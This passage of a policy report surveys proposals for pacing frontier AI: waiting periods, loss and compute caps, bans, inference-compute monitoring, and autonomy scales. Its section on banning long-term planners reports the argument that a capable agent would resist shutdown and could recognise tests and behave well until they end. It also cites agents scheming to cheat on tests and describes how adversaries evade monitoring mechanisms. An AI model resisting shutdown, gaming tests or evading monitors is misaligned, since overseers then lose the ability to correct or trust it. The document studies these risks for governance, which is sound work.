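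Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the legal version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, if kept up, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a similar delay for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They explain that the delay is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

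Both estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, so they are less independent than they look. Lifland also assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which favors the proposal. The proposal applies it only to significant improvements, so a developer could avoid the wait by releasing ten small improvements instead of one large one. To prevent this, the law would need to compare each new model with the last one that completed its waiting period.

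### Measuring progress instead of compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different trigger in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means a better model. A limit based on loss would tighten automatically as developers learned to train more efficiently, whereas a FLOP threshold loosens.

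A limit on loss can also miss gains in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss figures and noting that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Much of what makes a model a good agent comes from that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI data in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. A limit on loss would have treated the two models as equal and pushed developers towards more reinforcement learning. A threshold on total training compute would at least have counted the extra training.

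Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model could manage without the letter "Z", which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would do some good as part of a larger scheme.

### Capping research, and checking the cap

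Other proposals limit how much compute a company may spend on research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an illustrative company that devotes 64% of its compute to making its models more capable and 19% to serving customers. They would cap the share for capability work at about 15% and move the freed compute to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI research by a year, several times the delay from the waiting period.

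Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In Gan's economic model, taking it from customers early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Also taking compute from capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. This result counts against the idea that safety requires a slowdown, but it depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, and nobody has been able to measure that.

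A bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026 combines a cap with a waiting period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, report in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The training threshold helps determine which companies are covered, and the cap then applies to all of a covered company's research, including the agents it runs to do that research. This avoids much of Ord's problem. A developer could not escape the cap by training a smaller model and running it for longer, because the cap would also cover running the model. The cap would not restrict a customer who did the same thing.

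All these rules depend on someone knowing how a company uses its chips. For a threshold, auditors need one total per model, which they can compare with the size of the data centre and the length of the run. A waiting period is harder to verify, because the forbidden act can be as ordinary as an engineer asking the new model to improve some training code. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a waiting period requires audited reports on how a company divides its compute, since the company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. Embedded evaluators could help by reading research plans and talking to staff, but they would still have to classify borderline work, such as a safety experiment that also makes the model more capable.

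### Forbidding some systems altogether

Some proposals would prohibit certain systems, however slowly or carefully a developer built them. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures on a 2025 open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

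The precursor traits give regulators a trigger that does not depend on FLOP, and they let a ban take effect before superintelligence exists. But officials would have to test a model to find the traits, and by then the developer has already trained it. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the definition covers systems already in use. This objection is hard to avoid, because a trait that reliably comes before superintelligence is likely to appear in useful products first. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would prohibit an activity in a handful of laboratories and not affect existing products.

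*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Suppose a developer trains such an agent to collect as much reward as possible. People could reduce what it collects by switching it off or changing the reward, so a sufficiently capable agent would collect more by preventing them from interfering. The paper argues that testing cannot rule this out, because an agent able to defeat human control may also be able to recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

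The step about testing has become more plausible since 2024. In a September 2026 statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws cited recent reports of agents scheming to cheat on tests. Cheating for a better score differs from hiding a plan to escape control, but both make test results unreliable.

Since tests can't serve as the trigger, Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators estimate the resources needed to build a dangerous long-term planner, then require reports on those resources and control access to them. Compute is the easiest of these resources to count, so the proposal has the same weaknesses as compute thresholds. It also needs a definition of "long-term". Developers already use reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks that last hours, and there is no obvious boundary between planning for a day and planning for a year.

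### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, for example by making the rules too expensive for new competitors. Sacks would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than official approval in advance (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also called the fears about AI "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

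The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against this plan than against a general licensing scheme, because the duties would fall only on companies at or near the frontier, including Anthropic. It still has some force, because a leading company gains from a rule that fixes the pace for everyone, and the leading developers know more than any agency about the tests the agency would have to write. On liability, Amodei replies that regulation should supplement it and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage and agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability works best when a company can afford to pay for the damage and a court can trace it to the company, but neither may be true for a catastrophe.

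A second worry is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, which slower research would not take away but failed export controls could shrink. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so the United States should pause as soon as possible and negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree about how long the safety problems will take to solve, and neither has strong evidence on that.

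In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan question a premise that both sides share, that rapid gains in capability will have rapid effects. They accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the effects will arrive much more slowly, at the speed at which people and organisations change. They would put more effort into society's resilience, its ability to withstand attacks and accidents, which they consider the most neglected defence. Supporters of a speed limit can answer that AI research is an exception, because a laboratory can put a new model to work on its own code the same day, without waiting for any other organisation to adapt. For most other uses of agents the argument for resilience is strong, partly because it does not depend on measuring models correctly. A bank that can reverse fraudulent payments limits the damage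 from a rogue agent whether the agent's model took 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

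## Can the compute that agents run on be governed?

Inference compute, which agents use while they work, determines how many of them can run at once and how long each can spend on a task. A cap on this compute restricts both, and running more agents under the cap leaves less time for each. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. But Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A company with chips for a million ordinary agents could run 10,000 of these stronger ones.

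The supply of this compute is growing quickly. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The figures differ because running an agent takes memory as well as fast arithmetic. An agent works through a long history of instructions and results, and the chip has to keep a working record of it. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, notes that long conversations strain a chip's fast memory, so operators have to move part of the record to slower storage. The index behind Li's estimate therefore counts memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). A regulator who counted only FLOP would have underestimated the growth in capacity to run agents.

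If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, three years of growth would almost offset a hundredfold increase in inference per task (4.6³ ≈ 97). Inference is also harder to locate than training. Ord notes that developers gain a lot from training a model in one data centre but can easily spread inference over many, so a government that watched only the largest sites would miss much of the inference.

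### Why a fixed cap loosens

The simplest way to govern inference is to cap what an organisation may spend on it, but AI is getting cheaper so quickly that a fixed cap soon permits far more work. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this to a new car's price falling from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

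Suppose the manufacturer lets its purchasing agents spend $1,000 a month on compute, and each job costs $1. If the cost of a job follows the trend, the cap loosens as follows:

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one job | $1 | 7.7 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Jobs a month under the $1,000 cap | 1,000 | 13,000 | 169,000 |
| Cap that would still allow only 1,000 jobs | $1,000 | $77 | $6 |

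The trend may not fit office work, because the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill. It also tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so the manufacturer would have to keep switching models to get the full saving. The newest models may not get cheaper for a while. Epoch AI warns that a shortage of compute is likely if current trends continue, especially for the long tasks that agents do. That would raise the price of frontier models while smaller, cheaper ones caught up with today's frontier models. A spending cap would then loosen fastest for tasks that existing models can do.

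A cap on tokens would not depend on prices, but it would still loosen as models got more done with each token. Whoever sets a cap therefore has to keep revising it. A law could instead lower a spending cap automatically, for instance by 47% a quarter, but if prices then fell more slowly than that, the cap would tighten until it stopped ordinary work.

### Twenty mechanisms

A government could also use measures other than a spending cap. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers six monitoring mechanisms, which produce evidence of what agents use and do; seven verification mechanisms, which help outsiders trust that evidence; and seven enforcement mechanisms, which restrict or stop the agents. Ansari rates each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale and chooses the more cautious rating when in doubt.

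| | In commercial use | Ready in about 2–3 years | Needs about 5–10 years of research | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Token accounting; separate counts of cached and reasoning tokens; records of the region that served a request; customer identity and request tracing | Logs of which parts of a model a request activates | | Energy use per request |
| Verification | Signed tool calls; reports of capability tests; records of retrieved sources; visible reasoning | Attested execution in secure hardware | Mathematical proofs that a model produced an output; hardware certificates for each output | |
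| Enforcement | Access licences; output filters; geographic limits; rate limits; permissions for actions; sandboxes; suspension and shutdown | | | |

The evidence comes from the documentation of four vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) as it stood on 22 May 2026. Ansari found that vendors already use the technologies behind fifteen of the twenty mechanisms for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out capacity. Regulators could therefore require these technologies fairly soon.

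The top rating means only that a major vendor uses the underlying technology, not that outsiders can rely on it. For example, reports of capability tests get the top rating even though no vendor signs the results in a way that would reveal tampering. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's evaluation platform, which contributed to that rating, was due to shut down on 30 November 2026.

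Vendors also build output filters in different ways. Amazon sells an output filter that customers configure, Anthropic runs its own filters on its servers, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harmful content. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that customers have to call separately. A law that only required vendors to offer an output filter would therefore give very different protection depending on the vendor. To make protection more consistent, the law would have to specify who runs the filter and whether a customer can turn it off.

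### Token accounting, attested execution and rate limits

When the purchasing agent's harness sends the model a request, the provider counts the tokens in the request and the tokens the model generates, including any it uses for reasoning. The provider returns the counts with the answer, charges for the tokens and keeps a record. Anthropic separately counts tokens it has stored from earlier requests, which matters for agents because they often resend the same history at each step. A regulator who knew the model's size could add up an account's records and convert the total into FLOP.

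A regulator can learn little from the totals about what the compute is used for. Forty requests from one agent can look the same as forty questions from employees who share an account. The regulator also has to trust the provider's figures.

Attested execution reduces the need for trust. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware isolated from the rest of the machine. In simplified form, it works like this:

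1. The developer records a fingerprint of the approved model and software. This is a short code, calculated from the files, that changes if anyone alters them.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of what it has actually loaded.
3. The hardware signs that fingerprint with a secret key that the machine's operator cannot read.
4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

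If the fingerprint of the model the provider loaded matches that of the approved model, the regulator knows they are the same, without having seen the model's parameters or any customer's requests. If someone had retrained the model to ignore its safeguards, the fingerprints would differ. Attestation cannot show whether the approved model was safe.

Google, Amazon and Nvidia already offer suitable secure hardware, but none of the four vendors lets customers use it to verify ordinary requests to its models. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and considers offering such verification the easiest single way to improve the whole set of mechanisms.

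Rate limits control how fast a customer can use a model. The provider gives each account an allowance of requests and tokens, which refills continuously. When the allowance runs out, the provider returns an error and the agent has to wait. In May 2026 Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its fourth tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens. If a purchasing job takes 500,000 input tokens, the lowest tier would allow about 86 jobs a day and the fourth about 28,800. A regulator could therefore change how much work agents do by changing these limits, without new equipment. But each limit applies to one account with one provider, so a customer could get around it by opening more accounts.

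### Who the mechanisms can stop

The readiness ratings mostly assume that providers cooperate, so Ansari also rates each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary. Each is a developer, deployer, user or fine-tuner (someone who retrains a finished model) with one of three levels of resources, the highest being a state's. Here "deployer" includes whoever operates the machines that run the model. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rates adequate against each adversary.

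| Adversary | Few resources | Moderate resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Fine-tuner | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Users are the best covered, because vendors designed several of the mechanisms to stop them. The numbers for developers and fine-tuners are low partly because these adversaries act before the model runs, so many of the mechanisms in the taxonomy do not apply to them.

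Fine-tuners are dangerous because retraining can remove a model's safety training, as Ansari notes, citing experiments by Qi and colleagues. Safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour then fail. A separate filter or an account suspension can still work, provided that the fine-tuner does not also control the platform. Ansari's ratings leave out these outside controls, so they may be too pessimistic about retrained models that a commercial provider runs. The ratings are too generous in counting reports of capability tests as adequate against fine-tuners at every level, since Ansari concedes that a capable adversary could skip the test or submit a different model. Without those reports, the fine-tuner row would read 0, 1, 0.

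Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms as inadequate against a state-level deployer and three as partial: attested execution, signed tool calls and rate limits. A state can run models in its own data centres, where no vendor logs or filters the requests. It might also be able to compromise the keys that make signatures trustworthy.

The partial rating for rate limits looks too high. Ansari reasons that even a state must use commercial platforms to operate at commercial scale. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. A government that could direct even part of that 10% could run many agents without a foreign vendor's permission. Ansari accepts that inference-stage mechanisms cannot close this gap in control and points to export controls and restrictions built into hardware.

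### How reliable the ratings are

One author assigned all the ratings. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. The unweighted figure is 0.53. With only seven mechanisms, changing a single rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13.

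The raters disagreed on two mechanisms, signed tool calls and visible reasoning, which the second rater placed one step further from readiness. If the second rater was right, thirteen mechanisms have a commercial basis, not fifteen. Ansari considers signed tool calls the most robust mechanism against adversaries, which makes them one of the most useful in the taxonomy.

The adversary ratings are even less certain, because nobody repeated them, and some are hard to explain. For instance, attested execution gets a better rating against a deployer with moderate resources than against one with few, although a deployer with more resources should be at least as hard to stop. The broad pattern is more believable than any single rating, because most of the mechanisms run on the vendor's platform, which an adversary with enough chips can avoid.

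### Checking who the customer is

Ansari also judges that cloud platforms could use ten of the mechanisms as primary levers, national regulators seven, groups of countries five and voluntary industry schemes only one. Platforms could use the most because they can act on every request they handle.

Compute providers could also check their customers. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require providers to run "know your customer" schemes for advanced AI, like those banks use against money laundering. A provider would confirm who a customer is, keep records and refuse service where the law required it.

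The checks suit training better than inference. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, so the provider can ask questions before it begins. The 60 million purchasing jobs that would use as much compute involve 40 requests each, or 2.4 billion in total. A person who spent one second on each request would need 76 years without a break to review them all. Most of the requests would come from software and look harmless on their own. For example, a request to find out who sells a certain chemical reveals little unless the provider connects it with the requests before and after it.

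The provider may not know who is behind a request either, because its customer is often a firm that sells agents to others. OpenAI advises such firms to check their users but leaves the checks to them. The provider can therefore identify the firm that built the purchasing agent, but not necessarily the manufacturer that uses it. This is one reason some people propose giving agents identifiers.

All four vendors identify account holders and can trace requests to an account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. Ansari rates these measures adequate against users and deployers with few resources, partly adequate against those with moderate resources, and inadequate against states.

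Banking shows that checks on very large numbers of small transactions are possible. More than 200 jurisdictions apply international standards against money laundering, under which banks verify customers and report suspicious transactions. Authorities adjust the reporting thresholds over time, and national financial intelligence units cooperate across borders, because criminals split large sums into smaller ones to avoid attention. Someone running agents could likewise divide the work among several providers, none of which would see all of it. AI providers have no equivalent system for combining what they know.

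Providers could start by linking customer checks to rate limits. Small accounts would need little more than a payment card, while customers who wanted millions of tokens a minute would have to prove who they were and explain why they needed that many. This would make it slower and riskier to build up a large operation, but would do little about a harmful operation that needed few tokens.

### Four objections to regulating by inference compute

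*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) gives four reasons why inference compute is a poor basis for regulation. Osogami is arguing against rules that use compute to decide which agents to regulate, and only some of the reasons also apply to monitoring.

Researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the task, the model and the method. This uncertainty is a strong objection to a legal threshold, as the wide range in Ord's formula also suggests. It is little reason to avoid keeping records, because a provider can count tokens without assuming that any particular number is dangerous. It matters for monitoring only when the provider uses the count to decide whom to investigate.

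Several organisations can also run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about one another. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a harmful shortcut in each run. If 1,000 organisations each run it once, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one run finds the shortcut is about 63%, even though no organisation has used much compute. This weakens the case for monitoring as well as for thresholds, because each provider sees only ordinary use in its records.

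A third difficulty is deciding what counts as one run of inference. An agent might use 5 million tokens to work out a negotiating strategy and save it in a shared file. Another agent could later read the file and carry out the strategy with 50,000 tokens. Token records would make the second job look small, although it relied on the first agent's computation. Monitoring can deal with this only if someone also records where the strategy came from.

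When agents keep learning while they work, inference and training are harder to separate, so a rule that treats them differently is hard to apply. A meter that counts all computation on a machine is unaffected. Continued learning does complicate attested execution, because every update changes the model's fingerprint. Someone would have to approve each new version, or approve the updating process and accept less certainty about the result.

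Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. That avoids having to estimate danger from compute, but someone still has to observe the actions.

### Privacy

Better monitoring usually requires more information about customers' activity. A token count reveals little, but the content of the purchasing agent's requests would reveal the manufacturer's suppliers, prices and negotiating limits. Ansari compares monitoring this detailed to communications surveillance and says it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR allow enough of this monitoring for effective enforcement.

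OpenAI lets approved customers opt out of having their content stored. A hospital may have good reason to ask for this, but the opt-out removes evidence that investigators might later need. Attested execution could ease the conflict by proving, without showing anyone the text, that an approved filter was running. Governments have not yet created a legal framework for requiring it.

Borders also complicate the governance of inference. A user in one country may send a request to a company in a second, which processes it in a third on chips from a fourth. Still, governing inference may be the only option for countries with little AI compute of their own, because they cannot influence how a model is trained but can set conditions for its use in their territory.

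### Models on private hardware

None of the vendor-based mechanisms works when someone runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) on their own machines, because no provider is involved to count tokens, check identity or suspend the account.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users.

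Ord argues that if a model needs a lot of inference to perform well, whoever downloads it still has to pay for that compute, which makes open-weight models less useful to everyone, including attackers. But falling prices weaken this protection. If the cost of the Firefox attack followed the 13-fold trend, it would drop from $1,000 to about $77 in a year.

Compute still limits what people can do in private. A machine that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could sit unnoticed in an office and finish a job the size of the bearings order in 100 seconds, or about 860 such jobs a day. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist worldwide, assuming they run on cheap models. If 2 billion agents each did one such job a day, they would need about 2.3 million of these machines. That many agents would depend largely on big data centres,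 which governments can find and regulate, but a skilled attacker running a few agents would not need them. Controls on inference compute are therefore better suited to limiting very large populations of agents than to stopping a small, dangerous operation.

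## How can an agent's autonomy be graded and measured?

The amount of compute an agent uses shows little about how closely anyone supervises it. A purchasing agent needs about as many tokens to order bearings whether a manager approves every step or reads the log a week later. Rules about supervision therefore need a separate scale, and researchers have proposed several.

### Five roles for the user

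Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. The table shows the purchasing agent at each of their five levels, with the same model, tools and instruction throughout.

| Level | Manager's role | How the company buys the bearings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager searches the supplier database and decides whom to ask. The agent suggests search terms and summarises quotes on request. |
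| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the manager edits it. The agent collects quotes while the manager phones a familiar supplier, and the manager can take over any of its work. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks whether the deadline matters more than the price. The manager can comment or pause it, but may have no way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the $3,700 quote and asks the manager only to confirm the order or supply a missing password. |
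| 5 | Observer | The agent places the order. The manager can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, but do nothing else. |

Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in the kind of question the agent asks. Suppose the manager knows that the factory will not need the bearings until the 26th. At level 3, the agent would ask an open question, the manager could mention that date, and the agent would take the $3,300 quote with delivery on the 24th. At level 4, the agent would ask the manager to confirm a $3,700 order, and the manager would probably do so because the order looks reasonable.

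The manufacturer could move its agent between these levels by changing the harness and the screen, which supports the claim that autonomy is a design choice. The levels leave a gap between 4 and 5, because level 5 gives the user no way to steer the agent, while many products let users interrupt but never require them to do anything.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, has adopted the five levels. But one agent may operate at several of these levels in a day. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, reports that developers do not want a uniform level of control and often learn how much oversight they prefer only by working with an agent.

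### Scales that bring in capability

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. At level 2, the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control. At level 3, the system can do most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At level 4, it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at level 5, it can do everything without oversight or control.

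The word "can" ties these levels to capability. Two purchasing agents with identical checkpoints could get different scores if one had a weaker model that often needed help. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) goes further and defines autonomy as the complexity of the tasks an agent can reliably handle without help. By that definition, adding a checkpoint does not change an agent's autonomy. A capability-based grade helps predict what an agent could do without its checkpoints, but an inspector also needs to know whether anyone is checking the agent now.

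*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that scores a system's capability separately from its permitted autonomy. Capability runs from C1, a model or tool that gives results when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. Permitted autonomy runs from A1 to A5, and the levels are nicknamed for what people still do: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

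Reviewers first score an agent's capability, which sets the highest permission it can get, so a C3 agent can get A3 at most. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if not, lower the permission until it is. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system. Reviewers judge risk using the company's existing questionnaires, so another company could give the same agent a different permission.

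### One agent, three grades

One of ExxonMobil's agents finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It combines several smaller agents that detect a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate each smaller agent C3 but the whole system C4, because together the agents can plan and pursue a larger goal. The company runs the system at A3, where a supervisor approves consequential actions, because a bad repair job could corrupt other data. It could also run the system at A2, where the system recommends repairs and people carry them out.

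The table adds the grades that the other two scales would probably give.

| Scheme | Agent acts, with approvals | Agent only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 | 3, if the grader scores what the system can do |
| Zheng and colleagues | C4, permitted A3 | C4, permitted A2 |

If a law required continuous monitoring from level 4 upwards, its coverage would depend on the scale it used. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it would cover the version that acts with approvals but not the one that only recommends, so ExxonMobil could avoid the duty by switching to recommendations. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale or ExxonMobil's permission scale, it would cover neither version. On ExxonMobil's capability scale, it would cover both, even though people carry out every repair in one of them. The capability and permission scores are more informative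 together than either is alone, because an inspector who sees C4 with A2 knows that a change of settings could turn an adviser into a capable operator.

Translating between scales is not simple either. Staufer and colleagues treated Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' level 2 in their index of agents. But a level 3 agent on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale needs input only for critical decisions, which seems closer to the levels where Feng and colleagues describe the user as a consultant or an approver.

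ExxonMobil's A3 also combines two safeguards by accepting actions that a person has approved or that someone can reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates them, arguing that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. The separation is useful because the safeguards fail in different ways. A tired manager may approve a bad order, and a supplier may refuse to take the bearings back. A second ExxonMobil agent helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. The company limits it to giving advice, partly because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once it is down a well.

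### Reading the code

The least resource-intensive way to measure an agent's autonomy is to inspect its software without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Three researchers graded each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its component agents interact, when it consults a person, and how well people can observe it. Many grades each depended on a single setting, such as the one that determines whether an agent asks for human input at every step, only about when to stop, or never.

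Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy grade for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user, and eight could run any code they generated. The raters' overall kappa was 0.64, which indicates fairly good agreement, but kappa ranged from 0.67 for how component agents interact to 0.30 for actions. Actions are hard to grade because developers can add their own tools that do not appear in the framework's settings. A single grade can also hide variation within an application. Dream Team was among the seven, although one of its component agents requires a person.

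Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, which may be the most useful finding for governance. If that holds for other frameworks, their makers could change the supervision of many agents at once by changing a default. Some agents would be unaffected, since one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that keeps generated code inside a protected container.

### Counting the help an agent needs

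Code inspection cannot show how often an agent will need a person in practice. Feng and colleagues propose testing this with an "assisted evaluation", which proceeds in rounds:

1. The evaluator sets a pass mark, say 95% of orders correct, and lets the agent work alone. If it passes, it counts as level 5.
2. If it fails, a standby user begins to approve and reject its actions, as at level 4.
3. If it still fails, the user also gives advice, as at level 3, and becomes more involved in each later round until the agent passes.
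4. The log of what the user did determines the level.

This procedure fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is a design choice, because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed rather than how much its design requires it to ask for. Suppose a purchasing agent has no checkpoint and gets a fifth of its orders wrong. It would fail alone but might pass once a person began rejecting bad orders. The test would then place it at level 4, even though nothing would make it stop for approval in actual use. A safer test would also record whether the agent waits or goes ahead when nobody answers.

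Other researchers use simpler counts. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a work on agents for chemistry, suggests a rate of mandatory human intervention:

R = number of mandatory human approvals ÷ number of consequential decisions

If the bearings order has one compulsory approval and four consequential decisions, the rate is 0.25. If an evaluator counts all 40 of the agent's actions as consequential, it falls to 0.025, so evaluators must agree on what counts before they compare agents. *HERA* (2026), which assesses an agent that runs measurements on quantum devices, largely avoids that judgement. It counts every message an operator sends after granting autonomy, except those resent because of an outage. (Osogami's proposed limit on consecutive unsupervised actions would need a similar count.)

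*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) replaces levels with a continuous score for delegation, consultation and collaboration. The paper tests the score in the beer game, a simulation in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. The score was only weakly linked to costs, with more autonomy helping companies near the source of supply and harming those near the final customer. If the same happened outside the simulation, an autonomy setting that suited the bearing supplier's agent could be wrong for its customer's agent.

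### Records of real use

Developers can also measure autonomy by studying how agents are used after release. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, its coding agent, and a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers built on its models. In Claude Code, the median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

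Elapsed time is a rough measure, since a faster model finishes the same task sooner and so appears less autonomous. Approvals and interruptions are more direct evidence of supervision:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but the figures do not show whether users interrupt in time or notice the serious mistakes. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it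 asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic used Claude to classify actions by its customers' agents, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, while 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when none was involved, so the true shares of human involvement may be lower, but customers may also review actions in ways Anthropic cannot see. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result, and users may supervise agents differently in fields where checking is harder.

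A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure measures use rather than autonomy, since users may have closely supervised the tool for some of those hours.

### When approval is a formality

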